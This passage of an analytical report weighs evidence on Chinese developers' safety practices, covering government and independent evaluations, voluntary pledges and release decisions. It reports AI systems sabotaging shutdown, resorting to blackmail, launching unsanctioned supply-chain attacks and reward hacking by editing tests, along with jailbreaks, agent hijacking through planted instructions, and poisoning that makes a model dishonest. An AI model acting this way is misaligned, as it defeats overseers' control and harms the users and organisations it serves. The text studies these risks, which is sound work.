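DeepSeek concluded that R1 by itself was moderately safe, similar to GPT-4o from May 2024, and that the risk-control system raised its safety to a superior level. R1 received a less favourable rating, "relatively unsafe", on DeepSeek's own questions with the system switched off. Jailbreaks increased the rate of harmful answers from the tested models, and Longterm Wiki reports that open models, including R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, were particularly vulnerable. DeepSeek advised developers who build services on open models to add similar controls, but nobody can make them do so, and a person who wants harmful answers would leave the controls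 out.

In the ethics statement of its R1 paper, DeepSeek wrote that a jailbroken R1 could produce dangerous material such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's better reasoning made such plans more workable. It added that further training could weaken a public model's protections. These are critics' main objections to open weights, and the fact that DeepSeek raised them itself suggests that it had thought about misuse.

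The paper is limited evidence of DeepSeek's attitude. According to Nature's news coverage, the company added details on safety in response to the journal's reviewers, so it did not publish them entirely on its own initiative. A developer that wanted the prestige of a Nature paper had a reason to satisfy the reviewers whatever it thought about risk. The tests also measured only whether R1 would answer dangerous questions, not how much its answers would help an attacker compared with a search engine or an older model, and they did not cover loss of control. Nor does the paper show whether DeepSeek had similar results in January 2025, when it could still have acted on them before release. DeepSeek either released a model it knew was easy to jailbreak or found this out only after it could no longer recall the weights. Both possibilities reflect poorly on the company, though the harm from a model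 of R1's ability was probably small.

### What silence can and cannot show

Chinese developers do a good deal of testing that never appears in a launch document. To register a public chatbot, a company must give the Cyberspace Administration of China a safety assessment of more than 100 pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. It must also supply a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model must handle a bank of sensitive questions, which the Wall Street Journal put at 20,000 to 70,000. Companies have made more than 6,000 filings, including three by DeepSeek. The lack of disclosure in 813 releases therefore doesn't show that those models were untested.

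Most of this testing, however, covers subjects such as political sensitivity, violence and discrimination, and has little to do with catastrophic risk. The filings show that these companies can organise large-scale testing when they have to, so a lack of organisation is less likely to explain the absence of cyber and biological tests, although those tests need different expertise.

Some safety results may also appear outside model cards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the institute planned to issue certificates and publicise the results.

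DeepSeek's reported private evaluation is harder to weigh. Chang and Hsiao describe its subject as risks to public safety and social stability, a phrase broad enough to include political unrest as well as cyberattacks. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes one person's guess that there is a less than one in five chance that DeepSeek privately runs state-of-the-art dangerous-capability tests. That guess is compatible with DeepSeek having run less advanced tests. If both the newspaper's report and the guess are right, DeepSeek looked into frontier risks, but probably not very thoroughly.

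Keeping safety results secret also does harm, even when the tests are good. If a company finds that its model is dangerous and tells no one, hospitals and banks cannot prepare, outside researchers cannot check the method, and other developers cannot learn from it. So it is fair to criticize a company for staying silent, whatever it believes about the risk.

It's less clear that publishing safety results would show concern. Leikeji, a Chinese technology outlet, argues that American companies' safety reports work as advertising. Its example is Anthropic's account of a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, which made headlines in America and China and, in Leikeji's view, promoted the company more than a product launch could. If danger makes a model look advanced, even a developer indifferent to risk has a reason to publish. But Chinese developers want attention too, and they have mostly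 not sought it this way. Either they expect the publicity to do them more harm than good at home, as Sarah Sun suggested, or they have no alarming results to publish, perhaps because they have not looked for any.

Chinese institutions can publish frontier-risk results. Shanghai AI Laboratory published its findings in a February 2026 update to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. This rules out a general ban on the subject, but it doesn't refute Sun's explanation, because a laboratory assessing a range of models is in a safer position than a company announcing that its own new product is dangerous. DeepSeek's Nature paper suggests that a company can also publish bad news about its own model.

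For most of these releases, the lack of published results supports only the conclusion that the developer did not consider public evidence of safety necessary before releasing the weights. No rule required such evidence, and few customers seem to have insisted on it. In December 2026 DeepSeek promised to include risk statements in its future model cards. If it later releases a strong model without one, the omission will be more revealing than its silence about V3, because the company will have broken that promise.

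## Outside tests of the released models

Anyone can download open-weight models and test them, even if the developer has said nothing about their risks. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have published tests of Chinese flagship models since 2025, and so have two Chinese organisations, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Most of the tests measure how much a model could help an attacker, how readily it refuses to help, or both.

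### DeepSeek in September 2025

The first of these American evaluations is now mainly of historical interest, because DeepSeek has since replaced all the DeepSeek models it tested. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, published the results on 30 September 2025. It compared DeepSeek's R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights rather than through the company's own service, so DeepSeek's server-side guardrails did not affect the results.

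R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested, but under a common jailbreak it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in the material an AI agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

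The jailbreak result is unlikely to have surprised DeepSeek, which had described R1's weakness to jailbreaks in its own Nature paper that month. The hijacking result is more useful for judging attitudes, because a hijacked agent harms the customer using it, and even a company that cared only about sales would want to prevent that. DeepSeek's models also did badly on this test, which suggests that the company had neglected security in general, or wasn't yet good at it, rather than neglecting catastrophic misuse in particular.

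Openness alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since gpt-oss also has open weights. But CAISI's headline figure averages the American models' results, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss did by itself.

### The government tests of 2026

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The V4 evaluation, which CAISI (2026) published on 1 May, covered ability and cost but not safeguards. On nine benchmarks in five fields, V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

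That difference bears on the idea that Chinese developers publish weights because they think their models are too weak to be dangerous. DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly equal to two recent American flagship models, so it could consider V4 harmless only if it considered those models harmless too. That view was defensible in April 2026 because neither American model was in the same class as Claude Mythos Preview, but a company that claimed to match Mythos could not have defended it.

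Britain's AISI reported in July that V4 Pro occasionally refused its short hacking tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but this did not stop AISI from completing its tests. GLM-5.2's safeguards also did little to hinder testing. AISI found that, at advertised prices, a full attempt to break into a simulated company network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far into the network as Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker Anthropic model. Still, an attacker could make about seventy attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, which adds to V4 Pro's marginal risk.

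The most detailed government test of safeguards from that summer is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and its results are mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of a set of public jailbreaks. It never refused on ten longer tasks that asked for working exploits for known software flaws without giving a reason. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones. It resisted all the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. It also withstood attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American closed models.

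Z.ai had published no results of its own on hijacking, safeguards or cyber ability. Outside tests found both favourable and unfavourable results, which counts against the assumption that a developer publishes nothing because it has something to hide.

In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public uses them, including any classifiers that screen requests on the server. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without added protections, as someone who had downloaded them would. This is the right comparison for judging which model a criminal would find easier to use, but a poor one for judging how hard Z.ai and Anthropic tried to train their models to refuse, because part of the American score comes from a separate system that Z.ai could not have enforced on downloaded copies.

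America's CAISI and Britain's AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published preliminary results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before the weights were due (CAISI, 2026). One benchmark tested whether models could turn 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into attacks, with credit for each stage completed. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

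The institutes also used the simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two most reliable closed models. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

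Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. The American models could attempt them only because their system-level safeguards were switched off for the tests, so the scores compare the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary user could get from each one. An attacker might well get further with Kimi K3 than with a stronger American model that blocked the request.

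Moonshot therefore published the weights after two governments had announced that the model could complete such an attack and would not refuse to try. That counts somewhat against the company. But the same announcement rated Kimi K3 well below the strongest models, which could have reassured a developer already inclined to think the release harmless. The test was also narrow, since Kimi K3's overall cyber rating was based on a single benchmark. AISI had said it would test the model on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were out, but its blog listed no such test in late November.

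### Concordia's risk index

Government tests each assess one model at one point in time. To track many models over time, Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025, the first such platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises the first report, which covers the third quarter of 2025. The platform tracked models from 15 leading developers, including American ones, in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

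In each domain a model receives a capability score and a safety score. The capability tests cover skills such as exploiting software flaws and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The safety tests cover refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, and honesty, because Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning sign for loss of control. The risk index combines the two scores, rising with capability and falling with better safeguards.

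As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the index were the capability score multiplied by the share of safety points the model missed. A strong model scoring 80 for capability and 90 for safety would have an index of 8, while a weaker one scoring 50 on both would have an index of 25 and count as riskier. That ranking makes sense for hosted models. But if both models had open weights and someone removed their safeguards, the indices would rise to 80 and 50, and the stronger model would be more dangerous. The capability score therefore deserves more attention than the index when models have open weights.

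The first report found that the highest risk index of any model had risen over the previous year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Reasoning models were much more capable than others but about equally safe. Safeguards were uneven across the industry. On one biological benchmark, only 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful requests, and 35% refused fewer than half.

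The trends had diverged by the report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May. Concordia AI announced in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from changes to the platform, since the figures came with a new version, but a large rise in capability would fit the British and American results from the same summer.

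Safeguards against misuse have improved, as the prediction of late precaution implies, though customers and regulators could also have caused this. The lack of progress on loss of control is harder to interpret. Developers may take that risk less seriously, or they may not know how to address it, since there is no agreed method for training a model to stay under control. The trend covers American and Chinese developers together, so it is not evidence of a specifically Chinese attitude.

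### How the Chinese developers differ

In Concordia's first report, risk trends differed among Chinese companies. The risk indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen models and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry. The index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biology. Among American models, the indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed low in all four domains, but the index for xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss of control.

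In the summer of 2026, GLM-5.2 had better safeguards than the DeepSeek and Moonshot models that CAISI tested beside it, while Kimi K3 was more capable of carrying out attacks. Company rankings also change between model versions. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an audit that DeepSeek commissioned, found that the August version of V4 Pro was substantially safer than the April one and had less dangerous capabilities than the strongest open-weight models. The 94% figure applies to one company's model from May 2025, so it does not describe Chinese AI in general.

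Shanghai AI Laboratory compared models against two thresholds for each kind of risk, a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line at which development or deployment should stop. In its 2025 analysis, which included DeepSeek and Alibaba models, no model crossed a red line in any of seven areas. This gives some support to developers who thought at the time that their models were too weak to need withholding. The results were less reassuring about smaller dangers, since some models reached the yellow zone.

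In its February 2026 update, the laboratory added 17 more complex cyber scenarios and found that newer reasoning models were considerably better at persuasion and manipulation. It also found that contaminating as little as 1–5% of the data used for further training could make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. People who adapt a downloaded open-weight model may therefore damage its good behaviour without meaning to.

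### What weak safeguards say about a company

Safeguard test results depend on a developer's skill and resources as well as its concern about risk. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably, without also refusing a biology student's ordinary questions, takes skilled staff, many rounds of adversarial testing and computing power. A poor result may mean that a company made little effort, or that it tried and failed.

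A pattern across several tests can indicate a developer's priorities. GLM-5.2 did best at resisting hijacking, which customers worry about, and worst at refusing to write exploits, which professional defenders also pay for. This looks as if the company was following its market. The biological results fit that explanation less well, because GLM-5.2 refused more questions about pathogens than its Chinese rivals did, and few customers would pay for that.

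Inferring developers' beliefs from their priorities is harder still. An engineer may fear biological weapons but work for a company that assigns only two people to the problem for two weeks. A company that dismisses the risk may build excellent filters because a large client insists on them. Safeguards also differ among American developers. In November 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, gave a 1.4% chance that a single attempt would get past the chemical-weapons safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. That difference doesn't measure how much each company cares about chemical weapons.

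Open weights add another complication, because further training can remove a model's refusals. Safety training mostly teaches a model how to respond to requests it recognises as harmful. It does much less to erase the knowledge and skill needed to fulfil them, which remain when the refusals are gone. This applies equally to gpt-oss and Kimi K3. CAISI therefore describes its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall sees the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as exposing the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

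A developer can try to prevent a model from gaining a dangerous ability by leaving the relevant material out of its training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this approach was effective for open-weight models that work with proteins and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training could sometimes undo its effect.

A developer might put little work into refusals because it expects competent attackers to remove them, not because it is indifferent to catastrophic risk. It may think the effort is better spent testing what the model can do without refusals. That excuse is weak if the developer has not done this testing either.

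### American testers, Chinese testers and rivalry

The US government's rivalry with China is an obvious reason to distrust the American results. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the September 2025 evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A presidential plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and look for malign foreign influence. CAISI accordingly measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The Chinese models did so four times as often as the American ones, but this has little to do with catastrophic risk.

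Politics evidently influenced what CAISI tested and how the department announced it, but there is less sign that it influenced the measurements. CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it knew the results. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after finding in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more. It also credited GLM-5.2 with resisting hijacking attempts, which an agency trying to discredit Chinese AI could have left out.

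Concordia's results support the main American finding. In a 2025 test with 31 kinds of jailbreak, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. Concordia is a Chinese organisation that advises companies on AI safety, so it had no obvious motive to favour Anthropic and OpenAI over Chinese developers. The two sets of results are also fairly independent, since CAISI ran its own private safeguard tests while Concordia used established benchmarks. Shanghai AI Laboratory's work is less useful as a third opinion because the laboratory wrote the underlying risk framework with Concordia.

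The Chinese evidence weakens the impression CAISI's reports can leave that American models are safe and Chinese ones are not. The American models in CAISI's safeguard comparisons came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that did best in Concordia's first report. A comparison with Grok might have looked quite different. Concordia also found that, outside the few strongest models, open-weight and closed models were generally about equally safe, with biology the main exception.

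American models also have failings that the safeguard comparisons do not cover. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it published an inquiry into why another closed model, Mythos 5, had pursued such an attack. These attacks are closer to loss of control than anything in the American and British tests of Chinese models, which focused on what a person could get the model to do.

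## Signed pledges, leaders' statements and safety staff

Most of the Chinese developers whose models these organisations tested had promised to do their own testing. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), a set of six voluntary promises. The alliance works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, whose research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), drafted the text.

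### The December 2024 commitments

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Z.ai (under its older name, Zhipu) signed the pledge. MiniMax signed under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu, and ByteDance through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine. China Economic Review lists the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count of safety results, and all but Moonshot and StepFun were among the first signatories. Those two may have joined later, since CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026) gives a total of 22 signatories.

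Three of the promises bear directly on open releases:

- Under the first commitment, a company sets up a safety team, names a leader for it and defines "realistic safety risk baselines". It also adopts "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives".
- Under the second, experts red-team each model before its release or update.
- Under the fifth, the company describes the model's abilities, suitable uses and limitations, and tells the public about potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others".

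The other three cover data protection, the security of infrastructure, and safety research, including research on "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

The text sets no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. For large models, the testing clause prioritizes general abilities and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. It doesn't mention cyberattacks or biological weapons. A company could therefore claim to have kept its promise if it tested whether its model gives reliable legal advice but ran no dangerous-capability evaluations.

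The text contains no deadline, inspection or penalty, so a company indifferent to catastrophe could have signed to please the ministry. But Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, points out that the alliance's recommendations and joint pledge of 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that knew this might have seen its signature as a first step towards a legal duty. It might also have expected the duty to arrive whether or not it signed, in which case it had nothing to lose by signing.

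Signing was also a poor guide to what companies later published about safety. Alibaba, one of the first signatories, gave no safety results in its Qwen3 report. Moonshot was not among the first signatories, but it published red-teaming results for Kimi K2 within weeks of releasing the model.

CAICT presented a successor, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, in Shanghai in July 2025. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reproduced it in both languages. The new framework adds a promise to assess how people could misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in high-risk settings, which is closer to catastrophic risk than anything in the 2024 testing clause. However, it drops the phrase about "uncontrollable elements", which makes it weaker on loss of control.

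### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are stricter. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among the sixteen, although Singer reports that the organisers had approached others. Two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025 along with two American companies, according to MLex (2025). That brought the total to twenty. CAICT gives the same total for September 2025, so there were probably still only three Chinese signatories by then. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not signed by November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025).

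Signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and to publish safety frameworks that explain when a severe risk would be intolerable. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they also promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports the objection that nobody had explained how to hold companies to these promises.

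Even without enforcement, breaking this promise would expose a company to more criticism than breaking the Chinese one, because critics could quote the company's own published stopping point if it released a model beyond it. The three Chinese signatories accepted that risk, at least on paper. The absence of DeepSeek and Alibaba is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because a Chinese company may have been reluctant to join a scheme run by foreign governments, whatever it thought of the contents.

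### Where an undocumented release breaks a promise

A company that has signed both pledges might publish the weights of a strong model with benchmark scores and instructions for running it, but nothing about safety.

| Promise | What outsiders can see | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Chinese pledge: a safety team, a named leader and risk baselines | Nothing either way | Impossible to tell from the release |
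| 2024 Chinese pledge: "appropriate" measures for open-source releases | At most, the model's trained-in safeguards | Arguable, since the company decides what is appropriate |
| 2024 Chinese pledge: red-teaming before release | No results, though the company may have tested privately | Only if it did no testing |
| 2024 Chinese pledge: abilities, uses and limitations | Benchmark scores, perhaps some practical limits | Partial, if the limits are missing |
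| 2024 Chinese pledge: potential risks | No warning with the weights | Yes, unless the warning appears somewhere else |
| Seoul: risk assessment before deployment | No results | Only if it made no assessment |
| Seoul: a published safety framework | Whether a framework exists | Yes, if there is none |
| Seoul: no deployment if severe risks remain | Outside test results, if there are any | Only if the risk exceeds the company's own limit |

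Developers have most clearly breached the Chinese pledge's promise to warn the public about potential risks. That promise does not cover test results, so the missing results that SemiAnalysis counted do not by themselves break it. A developer could keep it with one honest paragraph in a model card, so lack of money or staff is a poor excuse for breaking it.

DeepSeek released R1 the month after it signed the pledge, but published its warning about jailbreaks eight months later, in Nature. DeepSeek could reply that the pledge sets no deadline for informing the public, though a warning is of little use to people who have already downloaded the model. In December 2026 it promised to publish risk statements, one of the methods it had agreed to two years earlier.

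The open-source clause leaves the most room for disagreement. CAICT acknowledges that simple back-end protections are hard to apply to open-source models, because harm can arise anywhere along a complicated chain of developers and users. An appropriate measure would therefore have to work even when the company doesn't control the server. The company could filter its training data, delay releasing the weights until it had tested the model, or publish a separate safety classifier. Alibaba could cite its classifier, Qwen3Guard, though it came out five months after Qwen3 and nobody has to use it.

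### Who has checked

Most of what is known about compliance with the Chinese pledge comes from the signatories. In July 2025, 18 companies described what they had done under each of the six commitments, and CAICT published the disclosures on a website. If all 18 were signatories, more than four-fifths of the eventual 22 took part, a good response to a voluntary request. However, the companies reported on themselves to the institute that wrote the pledge. In its 2026 report, CAICT counts the exercise as a success and thanks Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu for their help.

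CAICT has tested some signatories' models itself. According to ChinAI, CAICT published ratings that month for fifteen models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". These ratings suggest that CAICT was willing to embarrass companies whose cooperation it needed. They do not show whether the companies kept their promise to red-team the models before releasing them.

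No other Chinese body seems to have filled this gap. The China AI Safety and Development Association, under whose name CAICT presented the 2025 framework, did not appear to be set up to test models, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Some of its members do test models, but Singer and colleagues say the quality of that work is sometimes unclear.

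Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025) that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. A month later, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Z.ai had published its safety framework and was still implementing it. Both accounts can be right, because a company still implementing its framework has not fulfilled the whole commitment, but Z.ai had gone further than a company that only signed.

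Z.ai also returned a questionnaire about its safety practices in the summer of 2025, and DeepSeek did not, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). But Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't return it either, so a missing reply is very weak evidence of how much a company cares about safety.

Elmgren and colleagues also saw a warning sign in DeepSeek's absence from the July 2025 framework, which they called the second round of Chinese commitments. A reader commented under the article that this was misleading, because the second round was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and DeepSeek had just reported on how it was carrying out the first. The announcement partly supports the reader, since it lists research institutes as having launched the framework and describes cooperation with companies as the next step.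 DeepSeek's absence is therefore not good evidence that it had backed away from its promise.

### Convergence or only shared words

Singer sees the Chinese pledge as part of a surprising agreement between leading Chinese and Western developers that they need safeguards. Both sets of commitments cover red-teaming, transparency and internal safety teams, and some of the wording is identical, so Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. On this reading, a domestic version of a foreign idea is often a step towards accepting it. In 2023, for example, China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

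Singer also notes that the Chinese commitments leave out the red lines central to the Seoul commitments and focus more on data and infrastructure. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to reassure technology companies after an earlier crackdown.

China Media Project, which studies political language in China, doubts that the shared words mean the same thing. It cites standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in March 2025. Under these standards, a company that red-teams a model needs at least 2,000 test questions and must update them every month. The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". Sample questions sold as a supplement treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the seventeen original signatories contributed to the standards. CSET's translation of a Chinese standard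 on generative AI safety lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Ant and iFlytek among the standard's drafters.

China Media Project also tested the models by asking for Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but included similar praise.

These answers show that the companies follow political rules, which they would have to do even if they were very worried about biological weapons. The standards are better evidence because they show what a Chinese company was probably doing in 2025 when it reported red-teaming a model. It could have spent most of its effort on politics and never tested whether the model would help with a pathogen.

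The drafters' idea of safety was never purely political, though, and it has since broadened. CAICT's 2026 report discusses experiments in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged attempts to shut it down and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. This favours Singer's reading, but CAICT made the change, not DeepSeek or Alibaba, and did so more than a year after the companies signed. CAICT's report uses OpenAI as its example of how a developer can set limits for frontier risks. Its example from Alibaba covers personal information, content, model security and intellectual property.

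### Leaders and staff

Public remarks by leaders are easy to make, and some are about capability rather than risk. Jie Tang's prediction that a Chinese model would equal Mythos Preview was good publicity for Z.ai. It also makes it harder for the company to argue later that it skipped testing a model because it never expected the model to be dangerous.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has not spoken publicly about severe risk. If Astral Codex Ten is right that Liang takes superintelligence seriously, he is probably not silent because he thinks powerful AI is a fantasy. He may not expect powerful AI to be dangerous, or he may prefer to raise the subject with officials. He has had opportunities to do so, such as when Premier Li Qiang invited him to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report, as Singer mentions.

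Liu Shengyu, one of Liang's employees, has been far more open. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips. In September 2026 Liu published a personal blog post about living alongside superhuman AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates part of it. Liu expected that within six months or a year AI would write kernels as well as Liu did. Liu argued that refusing to help would change nothing because other companies would build the same systems: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

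This resembles the explanation that developers worry but feel trapped by competition, but Liu was writing about careers and inequality rather than cyberattacks or pandemics. Liu most feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves. Liu compared Anthropic's sole control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and gave DeepSeek's openness as a reason for working there.

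Someone with that view would consider it reckless to withhold weights and would publish them as a precaution. A developer could therefore care a great deal about one kind of disaster while releasing models that make another kind more likely. Liu does not address this trade-off. In the passages Zhang quotes, Liu does not say what should happen if a criminal downloads a model that can break into a hospital's network.

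The post is good evidence of what one engineer believes, because Liu had little to gain from it and cut one line of thought short out of worry about the censors. But it doesn't show much about DeepSeek's views, because the company had neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it when Zhang wrote about it five days later.

The reaction may help to explain why executives are quiet. Zhang found that Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported Liu, and some commenters dismissed the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as alarmism. Amodei also supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese founder who warned of catastrophe might seem to be siding with a company that many colleagues regard as hostile. If so, executives in China have a reason to stay quiet even if they are worried, and their silence is weaker evidence of what they believe.

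### Safety teams and research

Employing safety staff costs a company more than signing a pledge, provided that the staff do work it would not otherwise have paid for. CAICT reports that Alibaba and Tencent have set up bodies to govern AI safety. It also reports that in large companies one business department usually handles AI safety and struggles to coordinate engineers, lawyers and the rest of the group. Such a department may be unable to delay a launch, even if it writes good reports.

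ByteDance may have dealt with part of this problem. In August 2026 it reportedly created a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Seed, its model-building division, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. But TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit that grew out of a data team founded in 2023. Its work includes finding, generating and cleaning training data and checking its quality. ByteDance needs all of that to build good models, so it would have to spend most of the department's budget even if it didn't care about safety. The department's leader, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, which is more relevant to content moderation than to biological weapons risks. The department's rank is more promising, because its head may be able to object to a release as an equal of Seed's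 head.

Job advertisements could show whether other companies are hiring safety staff. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) examined vacancies at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026. They looked at products, chips, locations and sales but did not report on safety roles, so their analysis is not evidence that the companies had no safety vacancies. They found only one sales position among DeepSeek's 47 vacancies, which fits its reputation for putting research before revenue. A count of biosecurity or red-teaming positions would be similarly useful, especially if repeated after a company had raised money.

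DeepSeek has done some technical work relevant to safety, including methods for reducing reward hacking by AI agents, which Concordia AI covered in October 2026. Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent might alter the tests its program is supposed to pass instead of fixing the program. The problem is relevant to loss of control because a more capable system that had learned to do this could pursue its score in ways its developers did not want and could not easily see.

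But customers also don't want an agent that fakes its results, so even a developer that never thought about catastrophe would have reason to do this research. In CSET's terms, the research is a reducible cost, because a better product earns back some of the spending. Work on preventing a model from helping with biological weapons would be stronger evidence of concern, because few customers would notice the improvement.

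## Releases that were staged, delayed or withheld in 2026

Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all held something back in 2026, though safety was not always the most likely reason. Holding back a model can hurt a developer far more than signing a pledge, because users may go to a rival in the meantime. It can also make money, if people who would have downloaded the model pay for access instead.

### Alibaba's closed Qwen models

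Alibaba's most powerful models, sold under the name Max, were already closed in 2025. DeepLearning.AI's *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family* describes the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max as available only through Alibaba, while anyone could download Qwen3-Omni, which also handles audio. In 2026 Alibaba closed more of its range. Jordamøn (2026) reports in the newsletter AI Central that the company launched three closed models within three days around the start of April: an improved image generator, Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus.

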